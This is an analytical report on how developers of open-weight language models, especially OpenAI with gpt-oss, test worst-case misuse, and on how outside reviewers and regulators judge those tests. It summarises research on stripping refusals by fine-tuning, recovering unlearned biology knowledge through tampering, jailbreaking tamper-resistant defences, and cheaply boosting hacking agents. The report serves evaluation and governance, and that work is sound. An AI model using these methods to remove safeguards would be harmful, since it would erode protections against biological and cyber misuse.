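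METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the threat model assumed. As an example of what this excluded, METR describes a biology start-up that, perhaps without meaning any harm, retrains the model extensively and publishes the result, which other people then develop further.

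METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. METR reports that it kept its conclusions but removed one material passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published paper with the earlier draft on how OpenAI decides that a model has High capability. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, so readers can't tell whether the draft was clearer on this point, the one METR was least satisfied with. METR (2025) published the account on October 23, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the weights.

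### What became of the recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, one on safeguards and three requests for information. According to METR, OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR's table lists eight as implemented, so the ninth is presumably the one METR considered only partly addressed.

OpenAI's model card gives only combined totals for the three reviewers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent. These totals don't fit METR's figures. METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as urgent. If all 17 are among the 22, the other two reviewers made only five, so at most 11 recommendations could have been urgent, not 12. OpenAI may have split or merged some items, but it has not published the full list.

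METR does describe its own six urgent recommendations:

| METR's recommendation | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and retested every model | Implemented |
| Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures in which o3 had planted mistakes | Implemented |
| Show how biology and hacking scores change with more computation at test time | Published a chart for one test | Implemented |
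| Clarify the compute, skill and data assumed for attackers with few resources | Set out its threat model in the paper | Implemented |
| Report refusals before and after retraining, and separate them from lack of ability | Published scores for the helpful-only variant and described how it removed the refusals | Implemented |
| Publish clear criteria for High capability and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

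The first recommendation shows how useful an outside reviewer can be. Because o3 scored below the experts only on ProtocolQA, an inflated score on that test could have changed a model's classification.

METR's verdicts were fairly generous. It had asked for charts in both biology and hacking but counted the item as done after finding a chart for one test, although OpenAI's card lists charts for both fields. OpenAI reported a refusal rate near zero but didn't break it down by subject. The card also describes the extra training on laboratory procedures as a way "to confirm no harmful uplift", whereas METR had recommended it for the opposite purpose, to push the model's score as high as possible.

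OpenAI lists three urgent recommendations that it rejected. They presumably came from the other reviewers, since METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's recommendations. One of the three was to let the model choose the best of several attempts on every test. OpenAI had done this on some tests and expected little further gain from doing it on the rest.

Another reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it provided evidence that no other test did, and said that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

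The remaining proposal was, in effect, to calculate how well an attacker would do by using a closed model for every question it will answer and an open model for the rest. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little, because closed models already answered the harmless questions that make up most of its tests. That is true of these tests, but it also means they cannot measure how useful an open model would be to someone whom closed models refuse to help.

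### The missing pass mark

METR asked OpenAI what would lead it to rate a model High, for example which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more".

When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure used to register them.

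Some of the criteria are public. The model card uses the experts' 80th-percentile score as an "indicative threshold" for TroubleshootingBench, and it reports that gpt-oss fell short of the thresholds for debugging laboratory procedures. OpenAI has not explained how it combines the tests when a model passes some and fails others, as the retrained gpt-oss did. That model beat the experts on the Gryphon questions, lost to them on both debugging tests, and on Tacit Knowledge beat one expert baseline (63%) but not the other (80%). Its classification would depend on the rule, as these invented examples show:

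| Possible rule for High capability | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Beats the experts on all four tests | Below High |
| Beats the experts on at least two tests, with 63% as the Tacit Knowledge baseline | High |
| Beats the experts on at least two tests, with 80% as the Tacit Knowledge baseline | Below High |
| Beats the experts on at least one debugging test | Below High |

All four rules are defensible. A reader who knows every score but not the rule cannot tell how far below High gpt-oss was, or how much better the next model could be before OpenAI withheld it.

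A developer that is free to choose the rule after seeing the scores can also fool itself. Suppose it has four reasonable rules, each with a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one rule would clear the model is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

Real rules would share much of the same evidence, so the true figure would lie between 20% and 59%. Pre-registration means recording the rule before seeing the results, which removes the freedom to choose one afterwards. If OpenAI did this, it protected itself against the problem, but outsiders have to take its word for this because nobody else is known to hold a dated copy.

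OpenAI argues for using judgment because its tests are imperfect. Under its Preparedness Framework, it treats scores as indicative and weighs them with all the other evidence, including how robust the testing method was. The problems with ProtocolQA support this approach, since a company that mechanically applied a fixed pass mark to the faulty version could have reached the wrong answer. Including safeguards in the judgment is stranger, because High describes what a model can do, and few safeguards remain once the weights are public.

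A company that relies on judgment can still publish a pass mark, depart from it when a test turns out to be faulty, and explain why. METR would ideally like developers to publish defined thresholds and keep them unchanged from one model to the next, though it accepts that new tests make this difficult. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly and show each version to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. METR asked OpenAI to state its thresholds clearly and justify them, but not to prove that they were right.

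### Guidance from the EU, NIST and Concordia AI

Official guidance could settle such disputes by prescribing how developers must test. The most legally important text is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Kroet (2025) reports that 26 companies, including Google and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the Code, and that signatories must still comply with the Act.

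CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In practice, the European Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code.

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the possible measures in its *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

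The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones on the EU market. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Constantin notes that the Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk, so publishing the weights does not exempt them.

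By this measure, gpt-oss probably falls outside the chapter. An H100 chip can carry out at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that is common in training, so OpenAI's 2.1 million hours give an upper limit of about

2,100,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴

Real training runs achieve much less than a chip's top speed, so the total could stay below the Act's threshold even if the 2.1 million hours leave out reinforcement learning. The threshold is only a presumption, and a model below it could still count. Even so, the developer that published the most about adversarial fine-tuning may have been describing tests of a model that the EU rules did not require it to test.

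The American text is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This second public draft of voluntary guidelines mainly addresses the companies that first develop a model. NIST's AI safety body, since renamed CAISI, invited comments on it until March 15, 2025. The third text, the framework by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI, is also voluntary and covers open-weight models whose dangerous abilities are close to the frontier.

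| | EU Code of Practice | NIST draft | Concordia AI and Z.AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No, but it is a way to meet binding law | No | No |
| Whom it covers | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Mainly the original developers of large models open to dangerous misuse | Developers of open-weight models near the frontier |
| Fine-tuning in capability tests | An example of how to bring out abilities | One way to maximise performance | "A necessary step" before release |
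| Attacker budget for these tests | None | None | None, only four classes of actor |

### How hard the evaluator must try

The three texts set different standards for the strength of the simulated attack. The EU Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). NIST recommends that developers get the best performance they can, including by fine-tuning, and that, when interpreting the results, they allow for any extra effort or resources a real attacker could put in. Tse and colleagues want developers to find out what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights.

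The EU standard depends most on which attackers the developer assumes. Meta assumed that people misusing Code World Model would not be experts in developing language models, and so did no fine-tuning. A company could use similar reasoning to argue that a weak test "matched" its attackers. Other parts of the Code make that argument harder. Signatories must minimise the risk of underestimating a model, and the Code's definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards. Safeguards must also hold up against fine-tuning attacks, given how the company plans to release the model, which is a demanding condition if the weights will be published.

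For the theft of unreleased weights, the Code describes outside attackers comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It gives no similar description of someone who downloads published weights and retrains them. A developer can therefore follow any of the three texts whether it spends $10,000 or $5 million on fine-tuning, provided it can defend the choice.

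Both the EU and NIST texts call for developers to leave a safety margin. Signatories to the Code must allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability and for improvements after the assessment. NIST suggests a larger margin for harms that are more severe or less certain. Neither text specifies the margin's size, which can affect the result. If the threshold is 60, a retrained model that scores 52 passes with a margin of 5 but fails with a margin of 10.

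In its advice on testing safeguards, NIST also recommends that a substitute task be at least as easy as the real harm. If a model fails at a task easier than building a weapon, that is reassuring, but failure at a harder task is weak evidence that it is safe. OpenAI's biology tests are hard to judge by this rule because nobody has shown whether correcting an unfamiliar laboratory procedure on paper is easier or harder than the steps a novice would have to complete.

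### What developers must disclose

The EU Code bears directly on METR's dispute with OpenAI. For risks such as biological weapons, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and explain how they use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of this material. Keeping a pass mark secret from the regulator would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. It is less clear how precise a tier must be. Neither the biological tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework nor the company's earlier definition of High contains a test score.

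Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must also send the AI Office a report. The report must explain how the signatory brought out the model's abilities, give all the relevant results, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also justify the release, state the safety margin, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For an open-weight model, one such condition would be the development of a cheaper or better fine-tuning method.

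The public may see much less, because companies have to publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. In its draft, by contrast, NIST recommends regular public reports with as much detail on methods as is safe, and records that would let somebody reproduce each capability test. Records of attempts to break a model's safeguards should include the testers' expertise, resources and time.

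The Code also gives outside evaluators more independence than METR had. After a model reaches the market, signatories must give enough qualified outside evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. A company can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. But these rules apply after release, when the developer of an open-weight model can no longer withdraw it.

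Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal workings of an open-weight model. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. But they recommend basing risk thresholds on an overall judgment of the model's abilities, its likely users, the setting and society's defences. That leaves outsiders with the same difficulty METR had with OpenAI.

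Z.AI's own practice is also hard to compare with the framework. Tse and colleagues present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example but do not say whether anyone fine-tuned the model as an attacker would.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone with the hardware can download gpt-oss, repeat the public tests, remove the refusals and try to train the model further. If an independent team raised the model's biology scores well above those OpenAI reported, that would show OpenAI's worst-case estimate was too low. A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence that the estimate was right.

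OpenAI's retrained versions remain private, and SecureBio is the only outside organisation that OpenAI names as having tested one. SecureBio found that this version remained below o3 in reliability and depth. That finding is therefore the best independent evidence about the result of OpenAI's evaluation, while METR's review is evidence about the method. Neither can confirm that OpenAI applied its internal thresholds correctly, because OpenAI has not published them.

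The AI Office can require companies covered by the EU rules to provide far more information than the public can see. People outside the Office can often test an open-weight model more easily than they can find out how its developer tested it. For example, an outsider could fine-tune Gemma 4 to look for dangerous abilities, but couldn't learn from Google's published reports whether the company had already done so.

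## Do the assumed budgets understate real attackers?

An evaluator who gives the simulated attacker too small a budget will measure too little danger. For that to happen, real attackers must have more of something than the simulated one did, such as compute, data or time, and having more of it must raise the model's score. If f(b) is the highest score that an attacker can reach with budget b, the error is

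f(b_real) − f(b_test)

An attacker with ten times the GPU-hours is no more dangerous if the extra training adds nothing.

This criticism applies to some developers far more than to others. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) studied the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a language model in 2025, reading the report on each one's most popular model. Six reports mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss report mentioned tampering tests, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. The researchers caution that developers may have done work they did not report.

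They also wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Their survey of reports stopped in October 2025, and that claim now needs qualifying. Thinking Machines has since reported fine-tuning Inkling to stop it refusing requests, although Inkling was not among the most capable models, and the Apertus team edited its models' weights for the same purpose. Moonshot compared two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this was not an attack on the finished model. As of early December 2026, OpenAI still appears to be the only developer that has published results from training a model to be more capable in the way an attacker might.

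For most open-weight models, the published training budget of the simulated attacker is zero. The question of whether a seven-figure budget is enough applies to only one experiment.

### What eight GPU-hours can do

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could gain from a very small budget of eight hours on one H100, with no help from a stronger model or outside data. They used a 32-billion-parameter open-weight coding model from Alibaba and existing software that let the model work as a hacking agent. The final test was 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students.

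The researchers tried five ways of improving the agent. They gave it more attempts, allowed more steps in each attempt, let it revise its instructions after a failure, trained it on its own successes, and let it redesign its own way of working. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the challenges on a single attempt. For less than $36 of compute, the best method raised the score by more than 40% of that figure:

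0.58 × 1.4 ≈ 0.81

The largest gain came from revising the instructions, which does not change the weights. Part of the rise also comes from how successes are counted. The baseline allows one attempt per challenge, whereas the improved score counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. That measure does not suit an attack on a live system, where the attacker may get only one try. In that case the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found takes more compute.

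None of this suggests that OpenAI's assumed budget was too small. One million dollars buys about 365,000 H100-hours at October 2026 prices, roughly 46,000 times what the Princeton-led team used. The team's result does count against testing a model more or less as downloaded. Meta gave Code World Model ten attempts at each hacking exercise but no training, and Google's last published hacking scores for a Gemma model came from the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

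An evaluator can spend millions on training and still miss a cheap improvement. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's for o3, and found that none had tried revised instructions, training on the agent's own successes or a redesigned workflow. Wallace and colleagues do not report letting gpt-oss revise its instructions between attempts. A reasoning model may do some of this unprompted, so the gain might have been small, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

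Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and then show that it has stopped. OpenAI did this for majority voting in biology, where the score stayed flat as attempts increased. In hacking, OpenAI estimated that the score would keep rising with hundreds more attempts, so by this standard the hacking test ended too early.

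### Data costs more than compute

The best evidence on the relative cost of compute and data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. Some were trained on all the data, and others on a version filtered to remove biology documents that could help with weapons. The stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8–9% of the documents. A milder filter, used in the last stage of training, had a small language model check the flagged documents and removed about 5%.

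The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions related to biological threats and about as well on everything else. The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on that subject. The models still resisted after about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless call this "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Anyone able to run 100 steps, they argue, almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, a newer relative of the H100. Even at the H100's price, which is probably too low for an H200, the cost is trivial:

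17 hours × 2 chips × $2.74 ≈ $93

The training documents were far more expensive than the compute. They came from WMDP, a public collection of 24,453 documents on relevant biology with an accompanying exam. Its makers reported spending more than $200,000 on the datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good training set might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require much expert time. At $20,000, the data would cost about 200 times as much as the compute. WMDP is also a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which would probably be harder to assemble.

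A budget stated in GPU-hours therefore leaves out the cost of data, which may be larger than the cost of compute. If OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss was too weak, the most likely reason is its data, since the training sets were small and left out the filtered biology documents. But a real attacker would face the same scarcity and would also lack the private datasets that OpenAI used.

An attacker can partly make up for the shortage by giving the model documents to read when it answers. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the right scientific abstract. Filtered models did well once they had the abstract. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

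OpenAI covered much of this route by giving the retrained gpt-oss a browser, although a browser cannot reach a private library of papers. O'Brien and colleagues respond to the finding in a footnote, arguing that if a search tool can find the answer, a person could use the tool without the model. That argument is weaker for a beginner who could find a paper but not understand it. Casper and colleagues add that, as far as they know, nobody has tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject can search as well as one that has it.

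Hacking is different because a model can generate its own training data by attempting challenges, and a program can pick out the attempts that succeed. Wei and colleagues trained their agent on only 33 of its own successful attempts, and it improved on challenges it had not seen. Training for twice as long on the same 33 attempts made the agent's later attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of trying many times. Similar training on a stronger model's solutions did not help gpt-oss.

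So the criticism that these evaluations use too little data is more serious for biology than for hacking, but a real attacker would also find good data hardest to get in biology.

### Other kinds of tampering

OpenAI attacked gpt-oss almost entirely with reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken a model's safety, including deleting some of its connections, merging it with another model, compressing it, and altering its internal activity while it runs. Research on tampering has focused on fine-tuning, and no existing test suite covers the full range of these changes.

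Evaluators who test only fine-tuning miss any capabilities that only other attacks would reveal. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of attacks, reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They made 65 altered versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 using eight "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. They then tried to recover the lost biology knowledge with 11 attacks, five that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or internal activity.

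The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and four of the methods. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing unlearned | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
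| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) as the first method to withstand rigorous attack, held up best. But Che and colleagues found that TAR had damaged the model so badly that its output was often not fluent.

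Their results also weaken the criticism that evaluators try too few kinds of attack. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also matched or beat a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute supplied and had kept from the researchers who built the defences. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests that many of the attacks exploit the same weaknesses. A developer that fine-tunes thoroughly has therefore probably found much of what the other attacks would find.

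The study is a limited guide to gpt-oss because it used one small model and measured the recovery of suppressed knowledge. It did not test whether tampering can teach a model things it never knew.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested open-weight models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, using well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. On three sets of harmful requests, the success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They conclude that evaluators should not test such safeguards by fine-tuning alone. The finding matters most to a developer that wants to rely on a tamper-resistant model. OpenAI did not claim that gpt-oss was tamper-resistant, and it had already trained the refusals down to nearly zero, so a jailbreak could add little.

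### One attack, many settings

Two evaluators can run the same kind of attack and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different settings, such as the learning rate or the training examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied several safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and warned against relying on them in their current state. Casper and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the results of tampering tests are sensitive to their settings, and that a safeguard which withstands one attack can fail against another.

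A hypothetical case shows how easily an evaluator could miss a successful attack. Suppose that only 5% of reasonable settings break a safeguard. If an evaluator picks m settings independently, the chance of finding at least one that works is

1 − 0.95^m

| Settings tried | Chance of finding one that works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 40 | 87% |

Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, which is one reason their results are so discouraging for defenders. After a release, many people try settings independently, and others copy the best result.

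Outside researchers tend to attack a defence harder than its designers do. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same kind of defence, the best defences last only several hundred training steps. One step usually uses several examples, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that people are poor judges of their own safeguards. Qi and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to a narrow and well-defined threat.

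OpenAI could see that its fine-tuning had removed gpt-oss's refusals, so poor training settings are not a concern for that attack. In capability training, however, a disappointing score could mean either that the model had reached its limit or that the settings were poor. OpenAI's team consulted colleagues who train models professionally, which makes poor settings less likely.

### Attacks after the release date

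Testing stops when a model is released, but attacks on it can continue for years. Since attackers can still use older methods, the highest score achievable with a given set of weights cannot fall over time. Suppose the safety threshold is 60, a retrained model scores 52 before release, and better methods add one point a month. The highest achievable score would reach the threshold after eight months.

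Cheaper computing has contributed little to this so far. In October 2026, $1 million bought only about 6% more time on an H100 than when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

An attacker's methods may matter more than their budget. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised models well above their advertised abilities, and they consider this hidden potential poorly understood in open-weight models. Continued training alone can also wear away defences against malicious fine-tuning, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why.

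The supply of training data has probably changed the most. OpenAI used o3, a closed model that might refuse an attacker, to write some of the practice problems for gpt-oss. An attacker in late 2026 can download open-weight models much more capable than gpt-oss, remove their refusals, and use them to write the problems.

However, someone who has a stronger open-weight model to write the training data could usually just use that model for the attack. By the time better teachers exist, gpt-oss is no longer the most dangerous model available, and its release adds little risk. This argument is weaker for small models, because an attacker might want to train one that runs on a laptop. It also does not apply to the strongest open-weight model of the day until somebody publishes a better one, which might take weeks or many months.

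### The biology start-up

METR's example of an actor outside OpenAI's threat model was a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the result.

The start-up is a harder case than a richer criminal would be. It employs willing biologists, may own years of laboratory records, and has no reason to hide. Those advantages would be the hardest for a group planning an attack to obtain. Wallace and colleagues did not simulate a company with that much data and expertise.

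Publishing a modified model also lets attackers build on what others have already spent. Suppose that the start-up spends $20 million on training and data and publishes the result, and an attacker then downloads it and spends $50,000 modifying it further. The attacker's model is now the product of $20,050,000 of work on top of the original release. An evaluation that assumes one attacker starting from the original weights would count only the $50,000. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through several rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently in different countries.

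OpenAI could reasonably answer that the start-up would be responsible for testing its own release, just as OpenAI was. But a start-up might not know how to run such a test, and the rules described earlier bind few companies of that size.

Even an attacker with no training budget can use a model that someone else has already stripped of its refusals. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot of a benchmark on terrorist misuse of AI, run by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, in which such models had almost no guardrails left. A helpful-only test measures what matters for these users, which is how capable the stripped model is.

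### What the safety institutes have done

Government institutes have contributed more through experiments than through statements about developers' budgets. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute helped write the study of 11 attacks, the survey of open problems, and *Deep Ignorance*. The nearest thing in these papers to a judgment on budgets is the comment that 10,000 steps is not very much, which is about the team's own attack on its own models.

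Casper and colleagues write in the survey that even when a model withstands thousands of steps, an attack of that length might take minutes and cost "tens of dollars". They are unsure whether anyone can make tampering costly enough to prevent misuse, or how much the shortage of training data hinders attackers. They also point out that researchers measure the effort behind an attack in different units, including tokens, steps, compute and labour, which makes it hard to compare budgets across evaluations.

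NIST's draft guidance asks developers to allow for a real attacker's extra effort. But neither the British institute nor its American counterpart, CAISI, appears to have published a minimum budget or an estimate of how far developers' budgets fall short.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Casper and three co-authors published in October 2026, reports that risk teams at both institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern.

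### The case that the budgets are large enough

Few attackers could match the money, skill, training system and private data behind OpenAI's simulated attack. Any group able to do so would also have to prefer fine-tuning a model to spending the money on laboratory equipment or on hiring a skilled hacker.

This is a strong answer to the objection that the assumed compute is too small, at least for gpt-oss. It only partly answers the objection about data, since OpenAI's private datasets were better than most attackers' but still small. It doesn't help developers that did no training, and it is somewhat weaker once people share their work, because then a single capable group is enough.

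An evaluator also has to limit the attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so every model would fail a test against an unlimited attacker. Evaluators can also reasonably leave out the richest governments and AI companies, which could build their own models. That reasoning does not justify leaving out the biology start-up, which could afford to retrain gpt-oss but probably not to build it.

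The second defence is that extra effort brought OpenAI little. Its additional methods for hacking added at most four percentage points, and majority voting in biology added nothing. Wei and colleagues also found diminishing returns from more attempts and more steps. They cite a formula that often describes how the share of solved tasks grows with the number of attempts, k:

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^(−b))

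Here a is negative and b is positive. If a model solves 58% of tasks on the first attempt, a is about −0.545. With b set to 0.5 for illustration, the score rises as follows:

| Attempts | Solved | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | – |
| 4 | 76% | 18 points |
| 16 | 87% | 11 points |
| 64 | 93% | 6 points |

Each fourfold increase in cost brings a smaller improvement than the one before. If OpenAI was already on the flat part of such a curve, an attacker with twice the budget would do hardly any better.

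This is a good answer to the objection that the budgets assume too little compute, because it concerns more of the same training. It is much less informative about new data or other kinds of tampering, since performance can level off with more compute and still rise steeply with something else. A model that has learned everything it can from 264 hacking challenges might still learn a lot from 10,000 new ones. It also doesn't account for later methods, which may not level off at the same point.

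The third defence concerns weak models, for which a helpful-only test may be enough. Let H be the score of a model without refusals, T the threshold, and G the most that capability training could plausibly add. The developer can skip the training if

H + G < T

Suppose that T is 60 and G is 15. A small model that scores 20 without refusals could reach 35 at most, so the developer would learn nothing useful from training it. A stronger model that scores 52 could reach 67, which is above T, so the developer would have to run the experiment.

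Some evidence suggests that G is often small. Che and colleagues' best tampering attack raised the original Llama model's score by only one point, because nobody had suppressed the model's knowledge. OpenAI's hacking training changed gpt-oss's score by less than the margin of error. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research finding that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them.

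But G also depends on who does the training. Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3 added nearly 48 points on the company's own hacking test, even with security material removed. An attacker with $1 million could not repeat that, but it shows that a gain of 15 points is not a general limit. The small-budget hacking results suggest that a helpful-only test should also give the model good tools and many attempts, which can add more than 20 points for a few dollars.

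With those conditions, the defence applies to models such as Apertus, whose developers expected limited ability to be the main protection. It applies less well to Gemma 4, because Google has published no scores that show how far the model is from a threshold. It does not apply to the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. These models already score high on hacking without adversarial training, so even a modest underestimate of the attacker could mean that a model judged to be below a threshold is actually above it.
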